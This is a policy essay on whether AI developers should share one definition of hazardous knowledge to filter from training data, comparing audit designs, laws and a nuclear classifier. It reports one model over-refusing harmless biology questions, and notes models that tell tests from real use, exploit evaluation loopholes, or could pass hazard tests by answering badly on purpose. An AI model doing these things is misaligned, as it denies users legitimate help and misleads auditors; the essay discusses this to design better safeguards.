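A shared filter might not work well for every developer, however. Chen and colleagues' constitution-based classifier failed on real training data, and a filter tuned to one company's data could likewise fail on another's. Casper and colleagues describe filtering experiments as expensive and error-prone, and note that filters still need to handle the many languages found online. A developer whose data is mostly in Hindi or Arabic would gain less from a classifier built on English papers. Small developers could rely more on shared definitions and labelled examples than on a finished classifier.

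A common rule can also add costs. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the most sensitive pathogen data inside secure computing facilities, which are expensive to run. They ask Congress to fund a shared platform, supported in operation by usage fees, so that small laboratories can comply. Without that money, the rule could shut out the laboratories that a common standard was supposed to help.

A common boundary would make models more predictable for the researchers who use them. Most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered more than 98% of harmless biology questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its mistaken refusals were concentrated in subjects close to the dangerous ones, where a virologist or biosafety officer is most likely to work. Different filters could cause similar trouble, and a model that lacks the knowledge may give a poor answer instead of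 refusing. With one published rule, researchers would know in advance which subjects a general model had never learned.

Researchers might still prefer several unpredictable rules to a single strict one, because they can now try another model. BioTIER's tiers are meant to keep useful knowledge available to them. Developers would remove only the narrowest tier and give verified scientists access to the middle one. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that this access is hard to manage, since people may share credentials and proof of identity doesn't establish intent. If developers responded by removing the middle tier too, vaccine researchers would lose useful knowledge from every model at once.

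## The case for each developer drawing its own

Researchers might accept such a loss if anyone knew the common boundary was in the right place, but defenders of separate boundaries think nobody knows this yet. Much of their case extends arguments about companies' overall safety frameworks to training data. They want developers to keep trying different boundaries, fit each one to the product they release, and stay free to move it quickly. They also worry about who would write a common text and who might leak it.

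### Boundaries as experiments

By late 2025, at least twelve AI companies had published or announced safety frameworks, which differed in scope and detail. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), this variety makes coordination harder but "may also reveal which approaches prove most effective over time". The same could be true of filtering training data, because filters often have effects that are hard to predict from their rules.

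Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of a protein model with 3 billion parameters. About three-quarters of the resulting loss in the model's general performance on viral proteins fell on a single family, the retroviruses. In a separate test of predicting the effects of mutations, the filter again hurt performance on retroviruses but hardly changed it for the family that includes influenza. They think one reason is that the unfiltered model was best at retroviruses to begin with, so its performance there had the furthest to fall. A committee drafting a rule about viral data could not have known in advance that the losses would be concentrated in one family.

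Rathi and Radford found that a lot also depends on whether the filter removes documents or tokens, which a common definition might never mention. To find the medical passages in their training data, they used a tool that identifies individual features inside an existing model, and labeled a token as medical when it strongly activated several medical features. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the data.

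The researchers trained one set of models on data with whole medical documents deleted. For a second set, they left the medical tokens in the data but did not train the models to predict them. For a third, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the models never saw them. With models of 521 million parameters, they varied the filters to remove from 3% to 50% of all tokens. Across that range, the token filters preserved knowledge of biology better than deleting whole documents did.

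Rathi and Radford tried to undo each filter by training their largest filtered models on medical text. For comparison, they used a model that had been trained on unfiltered data and then put through unlearning. In a separate test, they trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones.

| Filter | Medical text needed to undo it, compared with unlearning | Behaviour after refusal training |
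|---|---|---|
| Deletes whole documents | 1.5 times as much | Refuses ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones |
| Leaves medical tokens visible but doesn't train on them | 3 times as much | Refuses medical questions slightly less often than an unfiltered model does, and ordinary ones rarely |
| Replaces medical tokens with a placeholder | 13 times as much | Refuses medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model does, and ordinary ones rarely |

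The refusal results matter because a developer that filters its data still wants the model to decline dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is fairly easy. Two developers could use the same definition of hazardous knowledge and still release models that differ this much. But the largest model was tiny by frontier standards, and Rathi and Radford say that much more capable models might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

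These findings support trying many boundaries, but producing them didn't require companies to have different ones. Both teams trained models specifically for research and changed one thing at a time. Two companies' models usually also differ in data, size and later training, so an outsider can't tell how much of any difference between them is due to the boundary. Real attacks are too rare to show which boundary works best. A common boundary for released models, with an exemption for research, would have allowed every experiment described here.

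Defenders can answer that the effects of filtering change with scale, and only frontier developers can test it at frontier scale. Few companies would pay to train such a model just for research, so commercial models may be the only large experiments available. This is a good reason to leave developers some freedom, provided they publish what they find.

Most developers publish little about the boundaries they draw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem with safety frameworks, where public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. O'Brien (2026), the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, finds it hard to reconcile the positive results of that study and of Anthropic's with OpenAI's finding that halving the biology data made little difference. OpenAI published too few details to explain the discrepancy, so other developers can learn little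 from its experiment.

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI has published a more useful comparison. It removed cyber-related data from the training text for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026, and from the simulated tasks used in later training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Other developers can learn roughly how much such a filter achieves, but to repeat or improve on it, they would also need to know what Moonshot counted as cyber-related. A developer that defends its own boundary as an experiment should be willing to share at least that definition, if only with a trusted third party.

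### Fitting the boundary to the product

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that the "appropriateness and efficacy of any specific mitigation measure may vary" with the model and the way its developer releases it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can leave dual-use knowledge in and watch how people use it. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor users, so it has more reason to draw a wide boundary. A model for life scientists needs a narrow one, because its customers are paying for the knowledge near the boundary.

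Moonshot's and Anthropic's approaches to cybersecurity fit this pattern. Moonshot filtered its data because it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, offers one model in two configurations and blocks certain cybersecurity tasks in only one of them. If both companies had to filter cyber-related data as Moonshot did, Anthropic's vetted customers would lose knowledge that the company can already keep from everyone else.

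The right setting also depends on a model's size. Rathi and Radford found that an aggressive filter, one that deletes a lot of harmless text to catch nearly all the medical text, works better as models grow. A large model can relearn the harmless knowledge from the remaining text more easily than a small one can. A cut-off that suits a frontier developer could therefore noticeably weaken a small developer's model. Budgets matter as well. The most accurate classifier that Anthropic tested in 2025 was too expensive to run over a whole training set, so the team used a smaller one.

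Filtering is a clumsy way for even one company to serve different customers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that it yields "one model with one fixed set of capabilities". A developer would have to train two models to offer a vetted biosecurity laboratory one that can discuss advanced virology and everyone else one that can't. With the removable modules of Roland and colleagues, the developer needs only one training run. Four modules that can each be switched on or off give sixteen versions of the model. Anthropic has not used the method in any model it sells and isn't sure that it will, but if it does, it will have several boundaries of its own.

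All these differences, however, are between products, not companies. Moonshot and Reflection AI both release open weights, so they have similar reasons for a wide boundary, while OpenAI makes both open-weight models and monitored services. A common text could set one line for open-weight models and another for services. Marshall and colleagues already propose different access for different users, and would let specially vetted biosecurity experts ask about even the most dangerous tier to test what a model still knows. Developers also don't always tailor their boundaries to the product. OpenAI, for example, reused GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss. Although the need to fit the product is a strong argument against one line for every model, it is a weak argument for each company drawing its own.

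### Who would write a common text

Some critics fear that large companies, which have the specialists and money to draft a common boundary, would write it to suit themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* already aims to "establish best practices" for safety frameworks, so its members would be obvious candidates to write the boundary.

The developers who write a shared boundary could favour themselves without acting in bad faith. Suppose a wide boundary removed most of virology. A company selling a monitored service could train a second model with that knowledge and charge vetted laboratories for it. An open-weight developer can't restrict a model to vetted users once it has published the weights, so its model would be worse at biology. Some scientists would then move from free models to paid ones. Large companies might also prefer a definition that their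 filters already meet, leaving smaller competitors to pay for changes to theirs.

The evidence that this would happen is thin. The Forum's guidance on safeguards says that approaches it doesn't describe may be equally valid, which leaves competitors room to use other methods. Commercial interests also affect private boundaries, since a company that decides alone can keep whatever knowledge its customers will pay for. The risk of self-serving rules is more an objection to a few large companies writing them than to a common boundary. It is a good reason to have an independent body draft the rules, such as the Pathogen Data Board that Bloomfield and colleagues propose, and to include small and open-weight developers.

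### Revising the text as the science changes

Researchers have changed their methods several times in little more than a year. In August 2025 the leading experiments filtered whole documents. Rathi and Radford published their work on filtering individual tokens in January 2026, and work on removable modules followed in July. In November Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with active suppression, and found that larger models had a better trade-off between making knowledge hard to restore and preserving everything else.

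If developers had signed a common agreement in August 2025, it could easily have required them to delete every hazardous document and never train on one. That rule would now forbid two of the newer methods. Removable modules have to learn from hazardous text before the developer can switch them off, and Glarou and Jaggi's method trains the model against some of the text that the filter removed. A developer would have to persuade every other signatory to change the rule before using either method in a product.

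Researchers' views of what filtering can achieve have also changed. O'Brien now worries that *Deep Ignorance* painted "a too rosy picture", and thinks it was a mistake to play down the risk that attackers would give a filtered model hazardous documents they already have. The earlier judgement relied too much on the chatbots of 2025, and AI agents have since become far more useful, even to people who already know a subject. O'Brien thinks that robust protection for open-weight models is "bottlenecked on science rather than scaling known techniques", and wants developers to invest in that science immediately. These concerns suggest that a standard based on today's filters could soon look inadequate, though they aren't an argument for separate boundaries.

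Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* supports a law requiring developers to disclose their safety frameworks, which it says would standardise good practices "without setting them in stone". Each company would still write its own framework. Disclosure would help outsiders compare boundaries only if the frameworks described what developers filter, and many currently don't.

Slow revision is a problem mainly for texts that prescribe methods. A text that names subjects to remove, and lets developers choose how, would still apply after all the changes of the past year. Separate boundaries can also become outdated, as OpenAI's reuse of an older model's filters suggests. Even a company acting alone has to wait for its next large training run to apply a new filter, whereas it can update the software that screens users' requests at any time. A few months of negotiation would therefore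 delay a new filter less than it would delay most other safeguards. The delay would still matter to a developer that discovered a serious gap just before training began, so a common text would at least have to let developers remove more than it requires without asking first.

### If the list leaks

Developers have to keep a detailed list of removal targets secret, which is harder when many companies hold the same one. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their filtered data, their models and their retraining code, even though every protein sequence came from a public source. If ten companies hold the same list, and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak is about 18%, and any leak exposes the boundary of all ten. If each company has its own list, the chance that at least one leaks is the same, but a single leak exposes only one company's boundary.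 In practice the difference would be smaller, because the companies worry about the same weapons, so their lists must overlap, and several have already received topic lists from SecureBio. A short public list of subjects can't leak, so the argument applies mainly to keyword lists, labelled examples and classifiers. The argument is strongest against the plan to give every small developer a ready-made filter, which could give hundreds of companies the details. A trusted body could reduce the risk by keeping the details to itself and running the filter on developers' data.

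## The case for sharing only part of the boundary

Developers could share less than a full boundary and still give outsiders something to compare. They could agree on a minimum that each could add to, or keep their filters private and run the same test on their models. They could also let an outside body hold the definition, or agree only on how to report what each of them did.

| Design | Who writes the shared part | Who sees it | What an auditor could conclude |
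|---|---|---|---|
| Common core | Developers with outside specialists, or a regulator | The public sees the headings; developers and auditors see the details | The developer removes at least the core |
| Common test | Specialists who work for none of the developers | Developers see the subjects; only the testing body and auditors see the questions | The finished model knows no more than a set amount about those subjects |
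| Third-party definition | The third party's own specialists | Only the third party | How much hazardous text a filter misses, and how much harmless text it deletes, by one definition |
| Common report | An industry body or a regulator | Everyone | The developer's account of its own filter is accurate |

### How each design would work

To set up a common core, developers agree on a few removal targets, such as production methods for known chemical and biological weapons. Specialists then label examples for each target. Each developer builds its own filter, which must catch everything in the core and may catch more. An open-weight developer might add much of dual-use virology, while a company that monitors its users might stop at the core. An auditor runs the labelled examples through each filter and counts how many get past it. A core limits over-removal only if it also lists knowledge that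 everyone should keep. Every participant needs the labelled examples, so they could still leak, but this would expose less than a leak of the full boundary.

With a common test, the auditor examines the finished model and never sees the filter, which suits companies that treat pretraining as a trade secret. Developers with quite different filters can all pass, and they can change methods without renegotiating the agreement.

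A third party that holds the definition would examine documents instead. It could take a random sample of the text that a developer kept, run its own classifier on the sample inside the developer's facilities, and have specialists check what the classifier flags. The samples would have to be large, because if one document in 10,000 is hazardous, a sample of 100,000 contains only about ten hazardous documents. The third party must also decide how much to tell the developer. A miss rate alone wouldn't help the developer fix its filter, but a developer given thousands of labelled mistakes could train a classifier on them and reconstruct most of the secret definition.

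SecureBio, which already supplies several developers with lists of topics to filter, is the closest thing to such a body. Mueller and Donoughe report that it also keeps several of its biology tests private, licenses tests to multiple frontier developers and does pre-release assessments. These roles could conflict. Writing about AI audits in general, Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, argues that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the same firm helped design the controls under review (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). By that reasoning, whoever wrote a developer's list of removal targets shouldn't also audit its filter.

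Secrecy is also a problem because developers outside the arrangement can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government kept its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models private in August 2026, and that smaller developers objected. A third party would have to examine small developers on the same terms as large ones, probably at a subsidised price.

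A common report format requires the least agreement. Each developer would outline its own definition and state what share of its data it deleted, how often its filter erred, and how it measured the errors. There is a precedent for a shared format in the preliminary reporting tiers for biological safety tests that the Frontier Model Forum published in March 2025. But in the earlier audit example, developers A and B would both accurately report 95% removal, and readers still couldn't tell that B had left in far more hazardous data. They would at least see that the two definitions differ, which is more than most developers now disclose.

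### One developer's audit under a common test

Suppose a developer called Tern plans to release an open-weight model. The testing body sends Tern a list of six biology subjects, a paragraph describing each, and some practice questions. The real test has 1,200 four-option questions, 200 on each subject, and Tern never sees them. Guessing would give a score of 25%. A model passes if it scores below 40% on every subject and its overall score is below 40% by more than the margin of error.

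Tern builds a filter, tests it on small models, and starts training. A fifth of the way through, it uses the one interim check the rules allow. The model scores 55% on one subject. With 200 questions the margin of error is about seven points, so this is a clear failure. The auditor names the subject but reveals no questions. Tern discovers that its filter caught research papers on the subject but missed lecture notes. The model has already learned from those notes, and unlearning would mostly hide the knowledge, so Tern repairs the filter and starts again. It has lost a fifth of its computing budget, but it would have lost all of it if the first check had come at the end.

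When training is complete, the auditor asks for a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because refusals would hide how many questions it can answer. The auditor runs the test on computers that Tern can't monitor, with the model's search tools off and its reasoning effort at the maximum. The model scores below 40% on every subject and 37% overall. The test has 1,200 questions, which gives a margin of error of 2.7 points, so the model narrowly passes. With 400 questions, the margin would have been nearly five points, and the auditor couldn't have ruled out a true score above the pass mark.

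The result includes two further measurements. The model scores 82% on ordinary biology, two points below Tern's previous model, which is a rough indication of over-removal. The auditor also retrains a copy on a fixed quantity of hazardous text in a secure facility, and its score on the hidden questions rises to 49%. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so buyers and regulators need this score as much as the one from before retraining.

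The auditor then publishes the scores, the margins of error, the version tested, any business relationship with Tern, and what the test left out. Tern may comment but can't veto publication. The auditor can say that this model, without search tools or retraining, has little knowledge of the six subjects, but not that Tern's filter was well designed or that the model lacks knowledge of a seventh subject.

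Some of these terms already exist. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, companies give independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Companies may not train on the evaluators' test runs without permission, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These terms apply to models already on the market, but Tern's audit takes place before release.

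### Which existing rules could carry a shared definition

None of the main American or European instruments sets removal targets, but several provide for auditors, reports or standards that could support a shared definition.

The most immediate opportunity is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The signatories promise controls to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This wording covers monitoring what models can do but not removing knowledge from them. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company can't fail for leaving its training data unfiltered if it never intended to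 filter it.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company's standards are internal, and the six don't have to adopt the same ones. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai adds that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different rigour. Schellman sells this kind of assessment and would profit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these requirements undefined.

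The Accord could still lead to a common core. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They already have to write standards by the end of January, and each could include the same few removal targets if competition law allows it. The agreement would not be legally binding, and Amazon, Microsoft and Reflection AI have not signed the Accord. President Trump has also considered a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). If the board had its own specialists, it could maintain a definition that no company controls.

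The EU's rules have more legal force. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and for the most advanced models these include addressing CBRN risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The code of practice, which companies may follow to show compliance, lists filtering training data as its first example of a safeguard. But its illustration is data that could make a model misreport its own reasoning, not weapons knowledge. Each company also sets its own risk tiers.

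Before releasing a model, a company must send the AI Office a report that lists the topics the model is meant to refuse, but the report need only give a "high-level" description of the training data. The Office could ask for an equally specific list of removal targets, which would amount to a common report. It could also move towards a common test, since it already has a contract for biological evaluations that involves SecureBio. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested that the code's safety chapter is a minimum standard that may indicate what the rest of the world will come to expect.

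California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It covers catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with CBRN weapons. Each company chooses its own safeguards, but its framework must explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If developers agreed on a core and published it as a best practice, every large developer covered by the law would have to address it in its framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but adds a state oversight office. Both laws are better suited to a common report than to a secret test, though companies may redact details that would endanger public safety.

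A federal body could write the test itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has contracted SecureBio for biological research and development. Mueller and Donoughe say SecureBio has also briefed CAISI staff working on biology-related standards, but they describe no CAISI work on removal targets. The SAFE AI Act, one of three major bills before Congress, would give CAISI much more power, but none of the three was law as of December 4, 2026.

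*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government-set standards, so it could make a common test binding. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations. All three bills centre on evaluating models, which fits a common test better than a list of documents to delete.

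Congress has also become more willing to let states add to a federal minimum. A bipartisan draft reported in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was still meant to replace a patchwork of state regulations with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. A federal core could therefore coexist with a wider list in California. Developers would probably train their models to the wider list, since few would pay for a separate model for each state.

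Passing a law would not produce the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the audits and comparable reports in a proposed federal framework depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. The institute expects that putting both in place will take several years. If that estimate is right, a common report or a short core could be ready well before a reliable test.

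### Would the core shrink?

People who want one full boundary fear that a core would cover only what the least willing developer accepts. Suppose five developers would accept ten, nine, eight, eight and three of ten proposed targets, and that each shorter list falls within the longer ones. If all five must agree, the core has three targets. If four are enough, it has eight, but the fifth developer can leave a voluntary agreement. The problem is practical because some developers, such as Reflection AI, have put off filtering for weapons knowledge.

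Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups concluded that companies shouldn't write the rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, they asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could add to. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gives some support to their distrust. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer. Hashim is a critic, and the dispute is about powers to stop a release, not training data.

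If the shared core shrank to accommodate a reluctant developer, it would probably still cover the clearest dangers, because even that developer has little reason to keep weapons protocols out of it. The targets most likely to drop out are dual-use subjects such as virology, where removal also harms legitimate users the most. A core of three targets might therefore provide much more than three-tenths of the safety of a core of ten. The smaller core would be much less useful if the developer objected to filtering itself, because of the cost or the risk of a weaker model, since even the clearest targets could then drop out.

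### Would developers train to the test?

Defenders of separate boundaries also worry that developers would remove whatever the test measures and neglect the rest. Suppose there are 600 hazardous topics, the test covers 120 of them, and a model scores 85% on topics it has learned and 25% on those it hasn't. A developer that knows which 120 topics are tested can remove only those, and its model will score 25% while retaining four-fifths of the hazardous material. If the testing body draws its questions at random from all 600 topics and keeps them secret, the same model should score about 73% and fail.

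The test must therefore be secret, which rules out WMDP, whose questions are public, and probably any test that a developer has licensed and run itself. Tern's single interim check follows from the same concern, because a developer learns a little more about what the test covers from every result.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. A low score is a pass, so a model could pass by deliberately answering badly, even if its developer didn't intend it to. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Retraining the model on a small amount of hazardous text offers a partial check. If this restores the answers, including answers that the text doesn't contain, the model probably had the knowledge all along.

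Keeping the questions secret also shields them from outside criticism. A virologist can't object that a question treats ordinary vaccine research as hazardous without seeing the question. The testing body could publish old questions, as exam boards often do, but those about the most dangerous subjects could guide an attacker. It would have to show those to vetted scientists in private, including some who work on dual-use subjects near the boundary and would lose the most if the boundary were too wide.

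## Whether experts could agree on one line: nuclear and biological knowledge compared

A shared filter, a common core and a secret test all need specialists who can say which knowledge is hazardous. For nuclear weapons, a US government agency has already worked with one developer to do this. Biologists have lists of dangerous organisms and rules about risky experiments, but no comparable definition of dangerous knowledge.

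### How the NNSA and Anthropic built a nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, looks after the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 its specialists began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would give away dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they worked in a top secret environment and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been tested in such an environment. It did not disclose the findings.

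After a year of testing, the two organisations started work on a safeguard. The NNSA had to keep some information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic describes working within these limits as harder than the technical work. The NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it, and they turned it into a classifier.

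They also needed to test the classifier without using real conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some benign, from examples the NNSA supplied. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

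The absence of false alarms is limited evidence because the test included few benign prompts. If missed harmful prompts account for all the errors, nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, which leaves perhaps 80 or 90 benign prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a better than 40% chance of raising no false alarms on so few. In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. If ten of 100,000 conversations on nuclear topics were dangerous, the same classifier would produce about 1,000 wrong alerts and nine or ten correct ones.

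The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a portion of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that only discussed those events. Anthropic identified these as harmless using a second tool, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. Anthropic considers the classifier's performance on real traffic good but gives no error rate.

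The classifier monitors conversations rather than filtering training data, so it doesn't change what Claude knows about nuclear weapons. The NNSA's indicators could also help a developer label documents for a filter, but the filter would have only the documents to go on, not a series of questions that can reveal what a person is trying to do. Its mistakes would also be harder to correct, because a wrongly deleted document stays missing until the next training run, whereas Anthropic can review a flagged conversation again. A filter with the classifier's weakness would delete news reports about the Middle East. Chen and colleagues' best classifier on artificial documents failed on real training data, so good results on artificial text may not carry over.

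Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, questioned developers' safety claims before the classifier existed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) contrasts AI with nuclear systems, for which Cold War risk analyses established thresholds that society accepted. Governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable, and Khlaaf and West think the question calls for democratic deliberation. In comments published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf objected that "vague claims of capabilities" were displacing proven ways of evaluating technology. By that standard, a few hundred artificial prompts are weak evidence, although Anthropic calls the testing preliminary and the deployment experimental. The demand for democratic deliberation is harder to meet, because the officials who know most about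 nuclear weapons can't discuss the details in public.

### Whether other developers have adopted it

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 and said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint that any developer could follow in partnership with the NNSA. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* also described it as a model for other companies, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those companies could easily implement it.

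No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) on nuclear security, published five months after the launch, links to Anthropic's work as one possible safeguard but names no company that has copied it. OpenAI also works with the NNSA's laboratories and has put reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, but it describes this work as support for scientific and technical research.

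The apparent lack of adopters for the classifier is poor evidence that experts at different companies would disagree about the line. A company could have adopted it without saying so. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page warns that publications on AI and nuclear threats can be hazardous, and the Forum releases them only after expert review. Other developers may also see little need for the tool. OpenAI's and Meta's safety frameworks set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons but not for nuclear ones.

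The partnership has since been caught up in a political dispute. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that President Trump gave the order in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude. An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear whether the nuclear work survived that review. If several developers had been working from the same list of indicators, the government could have fallen out with one of them without putting the whole project at risk. But they would all still have depended on the NNSA to keep the list up to date.

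### Why nuclear weapons knowledge is easier to define

American law already has a category of secret nuclear information, which the Atomic Energy Act calls Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials they require, and the use of those materials to generate energy, except anything the government has declassified. People call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has seen it. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute.

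The Department of Energy and its laboratories also employ the people who can recognise such information. When the NNSA told Anthropic how to label a prompt, no other agency or scientific society had an equal claim to decide. So the classifier is good evidence that an accepted authority can draw a line, but it doesn't show that independent experts would all draw the same one. Developers who want a common boundary may need only an accepted authority, not agreement among independent experts.

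Developers can't filter training data using the legal definition alone. They train their models mostly on public text, which should contain very little Restricted Data, and employees without a security clearance would struggle to recognise any that had slipped in. The Phillips case also suggests that a model could assemble something secret from public documents that such a filter would leave in place. The NNSA's list of indicators is more useful to a developer than the statute, because it describes what to look for in terms that people outside the government are allowed to read. The NNSA would probably share such a list with other American companies, but it is unlikely to share one with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or Moonshot. A common nuclear line might therefore cover only the US and its close allies.

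Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, fit the legal category of Restricted Data less well because it doesn't cover ordinary knowledge about the radioactive sources that hospitals and factories use. This gap is significant because radiological weapons were the only kind for which Gupta and colleagues confirmed that a model gave non-experts material help.

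A nuclear line might also do less for safety than a biological one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Lackner and Kara (2025) think a non-state group could possibly build a crude nuclear device using information that is already public. The group's main obstacle is getting the nuclear material, which governments guard heavily. The Frontier Model Forum, which funded the workshops that led to the paper, reaches the same conclusion and suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than focusing on what models can do.

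The Forum also finds harmful knowledge harder to isolate in the nuclear field than in biology or chemistry, which seems to contradict the case for a nuclear line. But the workshops deliberately left out weapon design and considered theft from civilian nuclear facilities and sabotage of them. The worry there is that a model could combine large amounts of public information, such as regulatory applications and court records, and find weaknesses that few people would spot unaided. Lackner and Kara add that documents about one facility can reveal something about another with the same design. A filter could prevent this only by deleting much of the nuclear industry's public record, which exists so that citizens can scrutinise the industry. The NNSA can say what counts as knowledge of weapon design, but nobody could draw up a short list of documents that make a power station vulnerable.

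### What biology has instead

Governments have agreed fairly easily on names of dangerous organisms. The US keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only if they register and follow security rules. The Australia Group, an informal body of about forty governments, maintains common lists for export controls. The US also has a policy on high-risk research, which it rewrote in July 2026. None of these defines hazardous knowledge the way the Atomic Energy Act does.

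| Instrument | What it describes | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Information about nuclear weapons and materials | Sharing the information |
| US select agent list | Named pathogens and toxins | Holding, using and transferring them |
| Australia Group lists | Named pathogens, toxins and equipment | Exporting them, along with some non-public technical information |
| US policy on high-risk research, July 2026 | Experiments with dangerous outcomes, and certain research abroad | Federal funding |

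The select agent list would work badly as a keyword filter. It would flag a history of anthrax that gives no help to anyone making a weapon, and it could miss a description of a general laboratory technique that might help a great deal, because the description need not name a listed organism. The Australia Group controls some technical information but exempts anything in the public domain, where most of a model's training data comes from.

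The US government has moved away from lists. Its 2024 policy on dual-use research took effect in May 2025, and the White House approved a replacement on July 20, 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on the research's possible consequences. The law firm Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* likewise calls the earlier system "principally list-based" and the new one broader.

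The new policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives examples such as making an agent spread more easily, weakening vaccine protection, and recreating an agent that no longer exists. Projects near the line receive closer scrutiny, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says this includes independent assessments.

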